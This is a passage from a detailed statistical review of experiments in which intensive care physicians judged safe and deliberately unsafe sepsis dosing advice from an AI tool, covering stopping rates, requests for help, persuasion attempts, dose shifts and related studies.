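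### Other ways to grade the advice

Researchers can classify doses without judging whether they are harmful. In their 2023 vignette study, Nagendran and colleagues used real recommendations from the AI Clinician and chose 12 of their 24 cases by whether the suggested dose of each drug was similar to what doctors had given. This method measures only how far the AI departs from normal practice.

Festor and colleagues recommend that future studies base the criteria on legal documents, a panel of experts, or both. Legal documents can show which decisions might make a doctor liable. Sivaraman and colleagues used a panel much more extensively than the Imperial team did. They asked five critical care physicians, each with at least 15 years' experience in intensive care, to rate all 88 treatment options across six difficult cases. The physicians rated each option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient)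 to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's advice. If the ratings for an option differed by more than three points, the panel discussed it and agreed on a score. Otherwise, the researchers used the median.

The panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 options, nearly a third. Even experienced specialists sometimes rated several treatments, up to four, equally good for the same patient. For other patients, they found no treatment clearly good, and the highest score was only 5.

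Unlike two labels, a scale like this lets researchers see whether advice moves a physician from a poor choice to a mediocre one. They can also study borderline advice, not just extremes. Sivaraman and colleagues used the scores to measure whether AI advice led to better decisions, which the Imperial labels do not allow.

But the panel rated broad categories of treatment. For vasopressors, the main choices were no drug, one drug or several, without specific doses. The 84-year-old woman with the urinary infection would fall into the "one drug" category whether she received noradrenaline at the safe dose of 0.09 or the unsafe dose of 0.75, so the panel's ratings could not identify the kind of overdose that the Imperial team planted. Rating exact doses would require many more options per patient and would probably produce more disagreement over each. Sivaraman and colleagues also describe expert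 ratings as an imperfect substitute for knowing whether the patient would survive.

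## How often physicians stopped the advice or asked for help

Physicians said they would stop the AI's dose in 62 of the 76 trials with unsafe advice (82%) and in 44 of the 152 trials with safe advice (29%). In 8 of the 14 trials where they would have let an unsafe dose run, they asked for a senior physician's help or a second opinion. In the remaining 6 (8% of all trials with unsafe advice), they did neither.

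Festor and colleagues report these results mainly as percentages, so the counts in the table are the whole numbers that best fit those percentages and their significance tests.

| Physician's response | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the dose | 62 (82%) | 44 (29%) |
| Asked for help after seeing the advice | 43 (57%) | 55 (36%) |
| Did at least one of these | 70 (92%) | 55 to 99 (36% to 65%) |

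### An uneven comparison in the abstract

The abstract of the 2025 paper states that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones, but both figures are shares of trials, not of clinicians. More importantly, the 92% includes trials in which the physician would have let the dose run but asked for help, while the 29% includes only trials in which the physician would have stopped it.

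Physicians often asked for help after safe advice too, doing so in 55 trials. They stopped the advice or asked for help in between 36% and 65% of trials with safe advice, compared with 92% of those with unsafe advice. The lower figure assumes that physicians asked for help every time they stopped a safe dose, and the higher one assumes that they never did both in the same trial.

The unsafe trials suggest where in that range the true figure lies. Physicians asked for help in 35 of the 62 trials (56%) in which they stopped the unsafe dose and in 8 of the 14 (57%) in which they let it run, so asking for help was almost unrelated to stopping the dose. If the same was true in the safe trials, physicians stopped the dose or asked for help in about 55% of them.

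A consistent comparison either leaves out requests for help, giving 82% against 29%, or counts them on both sides, giving 92% against roughly 55%. Counting them probably shrinks the gap from 53 percentage points to fewer than 40.

### Why the count is probably 62

The paper reports that physicians stopped the advice in 83% of the trials where it was unsafe, which would be 63 of 76. But its separate rates for junior and senior physicians correspond to only 62 trials in total.

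Festor and colleagues classed 55% of the participants as senior, which makes 21 seniors with 42 unsafe trials and 17 juniors with 34. Seniors stopped 83% of their unsafe doses (35 trials) and juniors 79% (27 trials), for a total of 62. The calculations below use 62, though the difference of one trial doesn't affect any conclusion.

### Two p-values for the same data

Festor and colleagues tested whether the rise from 82% to 92% could be due to chance. The early version of their paper gives a p-value of 0.027, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The final version gives 0.0823, above that threshold, although the data had not changed.

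A one-sided z-test comparing 62 and 70 out of 76 gives the early p-value. This test divides the difference between two proportions by its standard error and considers only chance differences in the expected direction. With 63 stops, the p-value would be about 0.043, which is further evidence that the count was 62. For the final paper, the team applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests because running more tests makes a chance finding more likely. This tripled the early p-value and two p-values for requests for help, which rose from 0.0056 to 0.016 and from 0.0017 to 0.0051.

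The final paper describes all its tests as two-sided, but these p-values match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests with the same correction would give about 0.16 for the rise to 92%, and about 0.03 and 0.01 for the requests for help. The last two would remain significant.

Neither p-value for the rise to 92% means much, because this kind of z-test compares two independent groups, such as patients in two different hospitals. Here, both figures describe the same 76 trials, and the 70 trials counted in the higher figure include all 62 counted in the lower one. Adding the physicians who asked for help can only raise the total or leave it unchanged, so it makes no sense to test a hypothesis of "no difference".

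Physicians at least asked for help on 8 of the 14 missed doses (57%), which is a more useful figure. Because there were so few trials, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the data) is wide, from 29% to 82%.

### 228 trials from 38 people

The team's tests treat the 228 trials as 228 separate pieces of evidence. But each physician supplied six of them, and one person's answers probably resemble each other, because some doctors are more cautious than others or more suspicious of AI. Another answer from the same physician therefore adds less information than an answer from someone new. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

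$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

*m* is the number of trials per physician, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same physician, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. Each physician had two unsafe trials, so the 76 trials are equivalent to 58 independent ones if ρ is 0.3, and only 38 if ρ is 1. In that worst case, the confidence interval for the stopping rate widens from 73–90% to 69–94%.

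The main finding would hold even with only 38 independent observations for each type of advice, because the gap between 82% and 29% would still be more than five times its standard error. Smaller differences, such as those between junior and senior physicians, are less robust.

The totals also don't show how the stops were divided among physicians, and the published percentages fit two different patterns. In the first, 11 physicians stopped every dose they saw, which would account for all 44 stops of safe advice. They would have been refusing automatic treatment as such, so their 22 stops of unsafe doses would not be evidence that they recognised a danger. The other 27 physicians would then have stopped 40 of their 54 unsafe doses and none of their safe ones. In the second pattern, most of the 38 physicians stopped one safe dose each, probably because they objected to that particular dose.

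Trials with the same patient may also resemble each other. On average, only about 13 physicians saw each of the six unsafe recommendations. If one was much harder to recognise than the others, it could account for most of the 14 misses. The most likely one is the recommendation for the man with pneumonia, because his case was the only one that tested an unsafe dose of fluid alone. The paper's main text doesn't report stopping rates for individual patients.

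In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used mixed-effects models to handle repeated answers from the same participant, because these models can account for each participant's tendencies. A similar model that also accounted for differences between patients would suit the Imperial experiment. The Imperial team has put its data and code online, so other researchers could try this.

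### How well physicians told dangerous doses from safe ones

Measuring the physicians' skill requires combining the stopping rates for safe and unsafe advice. According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the team wanted to measure participants' "sensitivity" at detecting unsafe suggestions. In medical testing, sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, which is 82% here. In signal detection theory, it is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, regardless of how readily they report a problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who have to detect an AI system's errors.

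The theory assumes that each case gives the observer an impression that can be weak or strong. In this experiment, it is an impression of danger. Unsafe doses seem more dangerous on average, but some safe doses seem alarming and some unsafe ones seem acceptable. The physician stops a dose when the impression exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, which applies the theory to cancer referrals, explains that raising the criterion reduces both correct and unnecessary referrals, while lowering it increases both.

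Stopping an unsafe dose counts as a hit, and stopping a safe dose counts as a false alarm. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, sensitivity *d′* and criterion *c* are

$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)]$$

where *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For the Imperial physicians, *Z*(0.816) is 0.90 and *Z*(0.289) is −0.55. This gives a *d′* of about 1.45 and a *c* of about −0.17.

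A *d′* of zero would mean that physicians could not tell safe from unsafe advice. With a *d′* of 1.45, a physician who compared one safe and one unsafe recommendation would pick out the unsafe one about 85% of the time. The negative *c* means that physicians leaned slightly toward stopping, though this could be due to chance. They wrongly stopped 29% of safe doses and let 18% of unsafe ones run. The 95% confidence interval for *d′* runs from about 1.1 to 1.8, and allowing for repeated answers would probably widen it.

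Based on these measures, physicians with the same sensitivity would have to stop about 58% of the safe doses to catch 95% of the unsafe ones, and about 81% to catch 99%. A hospital that only told its physicians to be more suspicious could therefore lose most of the tool's good advice. To catch more unsafe doses without that loss, physicians would have to become better at judging the advice.

The abstract's comparison overstates how well physicians told safe doses from unsafe ones. Its 92% hits and 29% false alarms would imply a *d′* of about 2.0, but it counts requests for help only in the hits. Counting them in both gives a *d′* between 1.0 and 1.8, or about 1.3 if 55% is the right figure for safe advice. Including requests for help therefore makes physicians look much more cautious, but probably no better at telling the doses apart.

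In other experiments, people have been much worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When AI advice contradicted people's first judgement, they rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was correct. These rates correspond to a *d′* of only about 0.4 and a strong tendency to reject advice.

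The comparison favours the Imperial physicians for reasons other than skill. The unsafe doses they saw were extreme. Berger and colleagues' rates also cover only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer, whereas some of the safe doses in the simulation were presumably close to what the physician had just prescribed.

Pooling the physicians' answers will also usually make *d′* lower than a typical physician's if some physicians stop nearly every dose and others stop only those that alarm them. The 11 imaginary physicians who stopped every dose are an extreme example, because the other 27 would have been very good at telling the doses apart. Researchers can't solve this by calculating *d′* for each physician, because nobody saw more than two unsafe doses.

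The criterion may also change with the circumstances. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without AI help. Participants who received an AI recommendation accepted weaker evidence for a theme than those without AI, although their accuracy was similar. Some also lowered their threshold further during the experiment. If physicians in the mock ward grew more suspicious after an absurd dose, they might have stopped more of both kinds of advice. The slight lean toward stopping may therefore not occur with a tool that rarely gives dangerous advice.

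### Whether stopping a safe dose is a mistake

In signal detection theory, every stop of a safe dose counts as an error. This is reasonable for tasks where researchers know the right answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. The clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of them, and only 33 of those rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, an experiment with videos of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), about 16% of decisions went against correct AI guidance.

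In sepsis, it is harder to interpret why physicians stopped a safe dose. Some may have had sound clinical reasons, as with the halved noradrenaline for the woman with infected heart valves. Others may have objected only to a machine giving the drug, which isn't a failure of clinical judgement either.

If some of these stops were justified, the basic calculation underestimates how well physicians judged the advice. For example, if half of the 44 stops were sound objections, excluding those 22 trials lowers the false alarm rate to 17% and raises *d′* to about 1.9. The team could have learned more about which stops were justified by asking physicians why they stopped each dose, or whether they would let a nurse give the same dose if a colleague had prescribed it.

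How much is lost by stopping a safe dose also depends on how good the software is, because the physician will give a different dose that is usually sensible too. If the AI's doses are no better than the doctors', the patient loses little and the doctor loses some time. But if the AI's safe advice is better, physicians who stop 29% of it give up a considerable part of the benefit. The proportion of stops that would be correct on a real ward depends instead on how often the software gives dangerous advice.

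### Asking for help

Before the AI's dose appeared, physicians wanted help in 91 of the 228 trials (40%). Afterwards, they wanted it in 57% of the trials with unsafe advice and 36% of those with safe advice. Only the rise after unsafe advice was statistically significant.

At the initial rate of 40%, physicians would have wanted help in about 30 of the 76 unsafe trials. They wanted it in 43, so the unsafe advice seems to have prompted about 13 extra requests. This is a safety benefit, because hospitals want physicians who see a strange dose to call a colleague. But most of the 43 requests probably came from physicians who would have wanted help with that patient anyway.

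The same is probably true of the 8 trials that raise the figure from 82% to 92%. At the initial rate, 5 or 6 of the 14 physicians who missed an unsafe dose would have wanted help before seeing it, so their requests are weak evidence that they sensed anything wrong with the advice. But for the patient, why the physician called matters less than whether the senior physician notices that the dose is unsafe.

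Festor and colleagues assume that a senior opinion "would most likely lead to" the rejection of the unsafe advice. The experiment did not test this, because physicians only answered a question about whether they would ask for help, and no senior colleague took part in the decision.

The senior participants stopped 83% of the unsafe doses they saw, which gives a rough idea of what such a colleague might do. At that rate, a senior colleague would catch between 6 and 7 of the doses in the 8 trials, and the combined figure would be about 90% instead of 92%. This estimate may be too favourable, because the senior participants examined the patient, chose a dose themselves and then had to answer a direct question about the AI's dose. A consultant who hears about the patient by telephone might never learn what the AI had recommended. A case that misled one physician may also be more likely than average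 to mislead another.

Another difficulty is that a physician who asks for help without stopping an automatic dose leaves the patient on it until someone arrives. Noradrenaline works almost at once, so even a short wait could harm a patient on an extreme dose. The 82% is therefore the better measure of protection for a system that gives drugs automatically. If the system only advises, a physician can wait for the senior's opinion before giving anything, so the 92% is more relevant.

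### Junior and senior physicians

The registry entry listed a comparison of junior and senior doctors in advance, but the definitions of the two groups later changed. The entry counts senior house officers as junior, and registrars, fellows and consultants as senior. The papers instead divide the groups at five years of intensive care experience, so a registrar with three years of it would be senior in the registry but junior in the papers.

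Juniors stopped 27 of their 34 unsafe doses (79%) and seniors stopped 35 of their 42 (83%). Festor and colleagues call this difference a non-significant trend (p = 0.11). That p-value appears to be wrong, because an ordinary two-sided z-test on these counts gives about 0.66. The data are compatible with anything from seniors stopping unsafe doses 14 percentage points less often than juniors to 22 points more often, so they provide almost no evidence of a trend in either direction.

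The papers do not report how often each group stopped safe advice, so even a clear difference between the groups would have been hard to interpret. Seniors might stop more unsafe doses because they recognise danger better, or because they are readier to overrule a machine. In the ear study, for example, otology professors overruled the AI about twice as often as senior residents but were no more accurate when they did so. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, professors rejected its advice in 34% of cases, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents. These rejections led to a correct diagnosis 42% of the time for professors, 47% for senior residents and 17% for junior residents.

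Juniors and seniors differed much more clearly in how often they asked for help. The early version of the paper reports that juniors asked in 65% of trials and seniors in 25%. The final paper gives 70% and 28% without explaining the change. The early figures match the 98 requests that physicians made after seeing the advice, but the later ones imply about 106. The later figures may count trials in which physicians asked either before or after seeing the advice. With either set of figures, the gap is large enough to be convincing even if each physician counts as only one observation.

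Hospitals expect junior doctors to call for support, while a consultant may see little reason to ask another consultant about a familiar problem, so this doesn't show that seniors were overconfident.

Juniors stopped the unsafe dose or asked for help in 32 of 34 cases (94%), and seniors did so in 38 of 42 (about 90%). Festor and colleagues suggest that hospitals might let juniors use some AI tools only if they have access to senior advice. That seems a sensible precaution, but these figures don't show that seniors working alone are safer. If anything, juniors with someone to call did slightly better, assuming the person they called would have caught the error.

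### The nurse's attempts at persuasion

The nurse challenged each physician's answer to the stop question on one occasion, making up to three attempts. The nurse's arguments depended on what the physician had decided. Festor and colleagues reproduce the scripts in the appendix to the early version.

| Subject | If the physician would stop the unsafe dose | If the physician would let it run |
|---|---|---|
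| Patient data | The AI has seen thousands more patients than the staff have | Nobody knows whether the AI has seen a patient like this one |
| New technology | New technology is pointless if the hospital doesn't make the most of it | The staff may not really understand how the AI was made |
| Legal risk | The family might find out that the staff went against the AI | The family might find out that the staff followed a computer instead of their own judgement |

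Two of the 38 physicians changed their minds, both from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. The results do not show whether they gave way to the AI's supposed experience, the appeal to progress, the fear of legal trouble or simply repeated questioning.

Festor and colleagues report that 95% of physicians did not change their decision, with a confidence interval from 87% to 103%, which includes impossible rates above 100%. They used the Wald method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors as if the uncertainty were the same in both directions. This works reasonably well for rates near 50% in large samples but fails when nearly everyone gives the same answer. The team cut off some of its other intervals at 100%, which hides the problem without fixing it. An exact method, based on the probability of each possible count, gives an interval of 0.6% to 17.7% for the share who changed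 their minds, so the true share could be more than three times the 5% in the abstract.

To estimate how often a nurse could talk a doctor into accepting a dangerous dose, it is also better to count only the physicians who had not already accepted it, rather than all 38. If physicians stopped the dose at the usual rate before the challenge, only about 31 heard the arguments in favour of the AI. That would make the rate 2 of 31, or 6.5%, with an exact interval of roughly 1% to 21%.

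The nurse argued with the other seven or so physicians, who would have let the dangerous dose run, but none of them changed their mind. This is discouraging because a nurse questioning a doubtful order is one of the normal safeguards on a ward. However, with so few physicians, the true success rate of such challenges could be as high as 40%.

The nurse's arguments were also unusually weak in that none concerned the patient. A real nurse might point out that the patient's pressure fell the last time someone reduced the noradrenaline, or that the lungs sound worse than an hour ago. Such remarks could change a doctor's mind more easily than general claims about technology, for better or worse. The physicians had no working relationship with the experimenter who played the nurse, and some may have realised that the sudden objections were part of the test.

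Both physicians who changed their minds were junior. Two physicians chosen at random from the 38 would both be junior about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that juniors are easier to persuade. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the tool's benefits, its limitations and the legal position could have prevented the changes of mind, but they did not test one.

Physicians answered the stop question before the nurse challenged them, so the stopping rate does not reflect this persuasion. Counting the two changes of mind would lower the number of unsafe doses stopped from 62 to 60 (79%).

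## How far the advice moved the dose

A physician can stop a dangerous dose and still be influenced by it. Suppose a physician prescribes 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute for the 84-year-old woman with the urinary infection, and the AI then recommends 0.75. The physician raises their prescription to 0.23 and says they would stop the AI's dose. This counts as a success in the stopping rate, although the patient would receive about two and a half times the dose that the researchers considered safe for her.

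Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, object to yes-or-no measures because someone who disagrees with an AI's dose can choose any dose between the AI's and their own. The team therefore asked people for a number, showed them the AI's number, asked again and measured how far the answer had moved. In their experiment, 167 people recruited online predicted pupils' exam grades from facts about the pupils' backgrounds. Participants paired with a fairly accurate AI made significantly smaller errors in their second answers, but those paired with a less accurate one did not.

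Before the test, these participants had made 30 practice predictions and learned the correct grade and the AI's prediction each time, so they had some idea of how accurate the AI was. The physicians in the Imperial simulation never found out whether any of the AI's doses would have worked.

### A scale from ignoring the advice to adopting it

The Imperial team measured movement with a formula from earlier research on advice:

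$$\text{influence of AI}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

A value of 0 means the physician kept their first dose, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. In the example above, the physician moved by 0.13 out of a possible 0.65, so the influence is 0.2. Each trial gives one value for fluid and another for noradrenaline.

The formula works badly when the advice is close to the first dose. If the same physician had seen the safe recommendation of 0.09 and changed their dose from 0.10 to 0.12, the influence would be 0.02 divided by −0.01, or −2. That is ten times the influence of the dangerous recommendation in magnitude, and a few such cases can dominate an average. If the first dose had been exactly 0.09, the formula would divide by zero. The same happens for every physician who first gave the man with pneumonia no noradrenaline, because both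 the safe and dangerous recommendations for him are also zero.

The minus sign in −2 means that the physician moved away from the advice. Advice can cause such moves, for instance when an alarming overdose recommendation makes a physician cut their own dose, but the resulting values fall outside the 0-to-1 scale that the Imperial team describes. So do the values above 1 that result when a physician moves past the advised dose. Removing or capping these values would change the average, and the team does not explain in the main text of either Imperial paper how it handled them. In their eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the distance between the final dose and the AI's. This distance can always be calculated, but it can be the same for a physician who agreed with the AI from the start as for one who gave in to it.

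Shafti and colleagues treat the shift as a measure of trust, but it also depends on how sure people are of their own answer. The team drew on Bayesian decision theory, in which a person who combines two uncertain estimates gives more weight to the more reliable one. In the simplest case, the ideal influence is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2+\sigma_{\text{AI}}^2}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of the errors that the person expects from that source. A physician who considers the AI exactly as reliable as themselves should move halfway. If they expect their own errors to be twice as large as the AI's, they should move four-fifths of the way. A large shift can therefore mean that the physician trusts the AI or that the patient puzzles them.

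People generally give advice less weight than this theory might suggest. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people tended to weight their own opinion more heavily than an adviser's. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes an earlier experiment in which people gave the most weight to advice close to their own estimate and the least to advice far from it. If clinicians followed that pattern, the extreme doses in the simulation should have had little influence.

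### Dose changes in the simulation

The physicians changed their prescription for at least one of the two drugs in 105 of the 228 trials (46%). Festor and colleagues report the average shifts:

| Drug | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Noradrenaline (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

For some of these patients, 0.08 is a large change. Adding it to the safe dose for the woman with infected heart valves would give her five times as much noradrenaline.

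Noradrenaline doses moved eight times as far after unsafe advice as after safe advice, even though physicians said they would stop 82% of the unsafe advice. One reason is that safe advice was usually close to what physicians had already prescribed, so following it changed the dose little. The unsafe doses were much further away. Averaged over the six patients, the safe and unsafe noradrenaline doses differ by 0.36, so a physician could disregard most of an unsafe recommendation and still change the dose considerably.

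The eye-tracking paper allows a rough estimate of the influence. After seeing the advice, physicians prescribed noradrenaline doses on average 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendation and 0.04 away from the safe one. Adding the shifts in dose to these distances gives starting distances of about 0.38 and 0.05, so physicians moved about a fifth of the way to the recommendation in both cases. This calculation assumes that they moved toward the advice, and it combines distances from 19 physicians with shifts from all 38. But the result is consistent with Festor and colleagues' finding that the influence of AI did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

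Physicians may have given safe and unsafe advice similar weight when they adjusted their own doses. If so, they told the two apart much better when asked whether to stop the AI's dose. The evidence for similar weight is weak, because the shift in dose varied so widely that a small sample could easily miss a real difference.

Festor and colleagues write that unsafe advice probably had less influence because it was further from physicians' usual practice. This explanation doesn't fit the noradrenaline doses, which moved more after unsafe advice. It doesn't fit the fluid doses well either, because the unsafe advice was, if anything, closer to physicians' first doses. By the same rough calculation, the gap was about 195 millilitres per hour for unsafe advice and 250 for safe advice.

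An average shift can also come from a minority of physicians. In 14 trials, the physician would have let the unsafe dose run. If those physicians had fully adopted the AI's noradrenaline dose and everyone else had kept their own, the average shift would be about 0.07, nearly all of the observed 0.08. The stopping rate would then reflect all of the advice's influence. But if every physician had moved by 0.08, including the many who said they would stop the dose, the stopping rate would not reflect most of that influence.

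Festor and colleagues found that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. For the woman with the urinary infection, the unsafe recommendation clearly shifted the group's noradrenaline doses, but the shift was not apparent among physicians who did not ask for help. This is reassuring, because a senior colleague might correct the dose. However, only about 13 physicians saw the unsafe recommendation for her. If they asked for help at the usual rate, only five or six did not ask, which is too few to rule out a shift among them.

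The team also checked whether physicians who began with an unusual dose were more likely to accept unsafe advice. The physicians who most often missed unsafe doses had started further from the group's average, but the correlation was not statistically significant. With only 14 misses, a real link would have been hard to detect.

### How much a second look could explain

Some of the 105 changes might have happened without advice. A physician who has to prescribe twice may remember a blood result they had overlooked, or may take the repeated question as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

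The team ran no trials without advice to measure how much a second look alone changes the dose, but comparing safe and unsafe trials gives some idea. Physicians took a second look in both, yet their noradrenaline doses moved by only 0.01 on average after safe advice. A second look is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 0.08 shift after unsafe advice, unless some physicians would have changed their dose but were reassured by seeing a safe dose close to it. The fluid doses are harder to interpret. They moved more after safe advice than after unsafe advice, so a second look could account for a large part of both shifts.

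### Comparing doctors with and without advice

Nagendran and colleagues had avoided this problem in their 2023 vignette study, where doctors prescribed only once for each patient, with or without advice.

The 86 intensive care doctors included 31 consultants, 42 middle-grade doctors and 13 juniors, with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. The 24 patients came from the Boston records used to train the AI Clinician. Each doctor completed four practice cases, which were the same for everyone, and 12 main cases. The researchers divided the main cases among four arms: patient data alone (the baseline), data with peers' doses, data with the AI Clinician's doses, and data with those doses and an explanation. In the peer arm, doctors saw a graph of the doses Boston doctors had given to patients whom the AI Clinician placed in the same state, out of 750. The explanation listed the five patient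 features that had contributed most to the AI's choice of state.

Every doctor worked in all four arms, but with different patients in each. The table shows how much the prescriptions in each arm differed from those in the baseline arm, with p-values in brackets.

| Information added | Fluid shift (ml per hour) | Vasopressor shift (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' doses | 70 (0.87) | 0.04 (0.20) |
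| AI's doses | 90 (0.002) | 0.05 (0.010) |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 (0.007) | 0.05 (0.002) |

The AI's recommendations changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made little difference. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for the six tests would raise the p-value for the effect of unexplained AI advice on vasopressor doses to 0.06, but the other three significant results would stay significant.

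These shifts overstate the effect of the advice because they ignore direction. If doctors in one arm gave 50 millilitres more than the baseline group to one patient and 50 less to another, the average shift is 50, not zero. Two groups of doctors will always differ somewhat by chance, so each shift would be above zero even if every doctor ignored the added information. The 70-millilitre shift in the peer arm could easily be due to chance. The measure also can't show whether doctors moved toward the AI's dose or away from it.

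Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers' doses did, but the table only weakly supports this. The fluid shifts differ by just 20 millilitres per hour, and the researchers report no test directly comparing the two arms. A significant result in one arm and a non-significant one in another do not establish a difference between them. The formats also differed, since doctors saw a single dose from the AI but a range from their peers.

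Advice also changed how much doctors disagreed. Their prescriptions varied more when the recommended dose was higher than the baseline group's, and less when it was lower. This happened with both peers' doses and the AI's. A hospital that introduced such a tool to make treatment more uniform might therefore make it less uniform for some patients.

Doctors who viewed AI favourably did not prescribe significantly closer to its recommendations. More experienced doctors prescribed vasopressor doses slightly closer to the AI's, but experience explained less than 1% of the variation. When asked afterwards how likely they were to use such a system, on a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training averaged 2.55 and consultants 2.16. The advice had therefore shifted the prescriptions of doctors who were not keen to use the system.

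### Why clinicians accept part of a recommendation

Dose shifts do not show what doctors were thinking when they moved partway toward the AI's advice. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from past records. Fifteen were senior physicians, three were physicians in training, and six were advanced practice providers, who treat patients but are not physicians.

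Each participant made treatment decisions for one patient without AI and for three with advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose situations in which the AI recommended something different from what doctors had most often done. Participants could start or increase each drug, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

The researchers identified four patterns in the recordings:

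| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Relied on their own assessment every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected, adjusted or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Adopted the whole recommendation or none of it |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the recommendation every time |

Only the three clinicians in the "consider" group either accepted or rejected the advice as a whole. The most common pattern was negotiation. One clinician followed the advice to start a vasopressor but added some fluid after noticing that the patient had received none. Another agreed with the AI about giving fluid and was happy to use the amount it recommended. A third did not object to the recommended noradrenaline but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours.

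By the researchers' count, the advice had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI. Participants changed their decision completely to match the advice in 12 cases and accepted part of it in the other 15.

Participants chose the same combination of treatments as the AI in about 42% of the decisions they made with it. Much of this agreement was coincidental, because 33% of the decisions made without the AI also matched what it would have recommended. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

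Advice can also change people's decisions without making them agree with it. Without AI, participants made the same choice as most of the senior physicians 63% of the time. With AI, this fell to 50%, though this drop too could be due to chance. In the 36 decisions that differed from the majority's choice, participants fully agreed with the AI only six times.

Even some clinicians in the "ignore" group said the advice had made them doubt a decision they kept. Seniority did not seem to determine how clinicians responded to the advice. Both clinicians who relied on the AI were senior physicians, and two of the seven who ignored it were not.

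The study is too small to estimate how common these patterns are elsewhere. It also depends on what clinicians chose to say, so the researchers would have missed any influence they did not mention or notice. Nagendran and colleagues point out in their eye-tracking paper that thinking aloud can change how a person approaches a task.

### Three forms of advice in complex cases

Several of the same researchers then tested whether clinicians make good decisions when the AI's advice is often poor. In late 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians written cases of complex sepsis. More than 90% had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each physician worked through four to six cases, and the median time per decision was 106 seconds.

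The AI searched past records for the 100 patients most similar to the one in the case and calculated the death rate after each of 12 treatments. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice based on these rates. The first was a single recommendation, the treatment with the lowest death rate. The second was a list of two or three options to consider, and the third a list of one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the lists to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning and so protect them from bad advice.

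Every physician also made a decision on one randomly chosen case without AI. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if the expert panel had given the chosen treatment its highest score for that patient. They also simulated how often physicians would have chosen optimally if they had always followed the advice.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
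| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |

In the main analysis, physicians who saw one recommended treatment differed significantly from those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002), but no other pair of these groups did. The advantage of a single recommendation over no advice (p = 0.077) or over options to consider (p = 0.14) could be due to chance.

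The researchers originally planned to compare the panel's full seven-point scores, but switched to the share of optimal decisions because it is easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, the difference between one recommended treatment and options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049). In one additional analysis, a single recommendation did better than no advice (p = 0.008), but that analysis defined a good decision more leniently and adjusted for the quality of the advice. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that a single recommendation helps, but does not establish that it does.

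The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is much larger. The 31.8% figure comes from an exploratory simulation, but its 95% confidence interval is narrow (28.8% to 34.5%).

### How poor advice led to a better plan

To find out how physicians did so much better than the advice, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid decisions along one side and vasopressor decisions along the other. They called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the AI's recommendation for one drug and was one step away for the other. For example, if the AI recommended no fluid and one vasopressor, a small amount of fluid with one vasopressor would be adjacent.

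Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests that some physicians accepted bad recommendations because the AI had made them.

Physicians given good advice chose adjacent plans less often than those without advice (21.3% against 48.7%), while physicians given poor advice chose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%). The increase alone could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the contrast between good and poor advice was highly significant. With poor advice, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so many physicians had evidently changed a poor recommendation into a better plan close to it.

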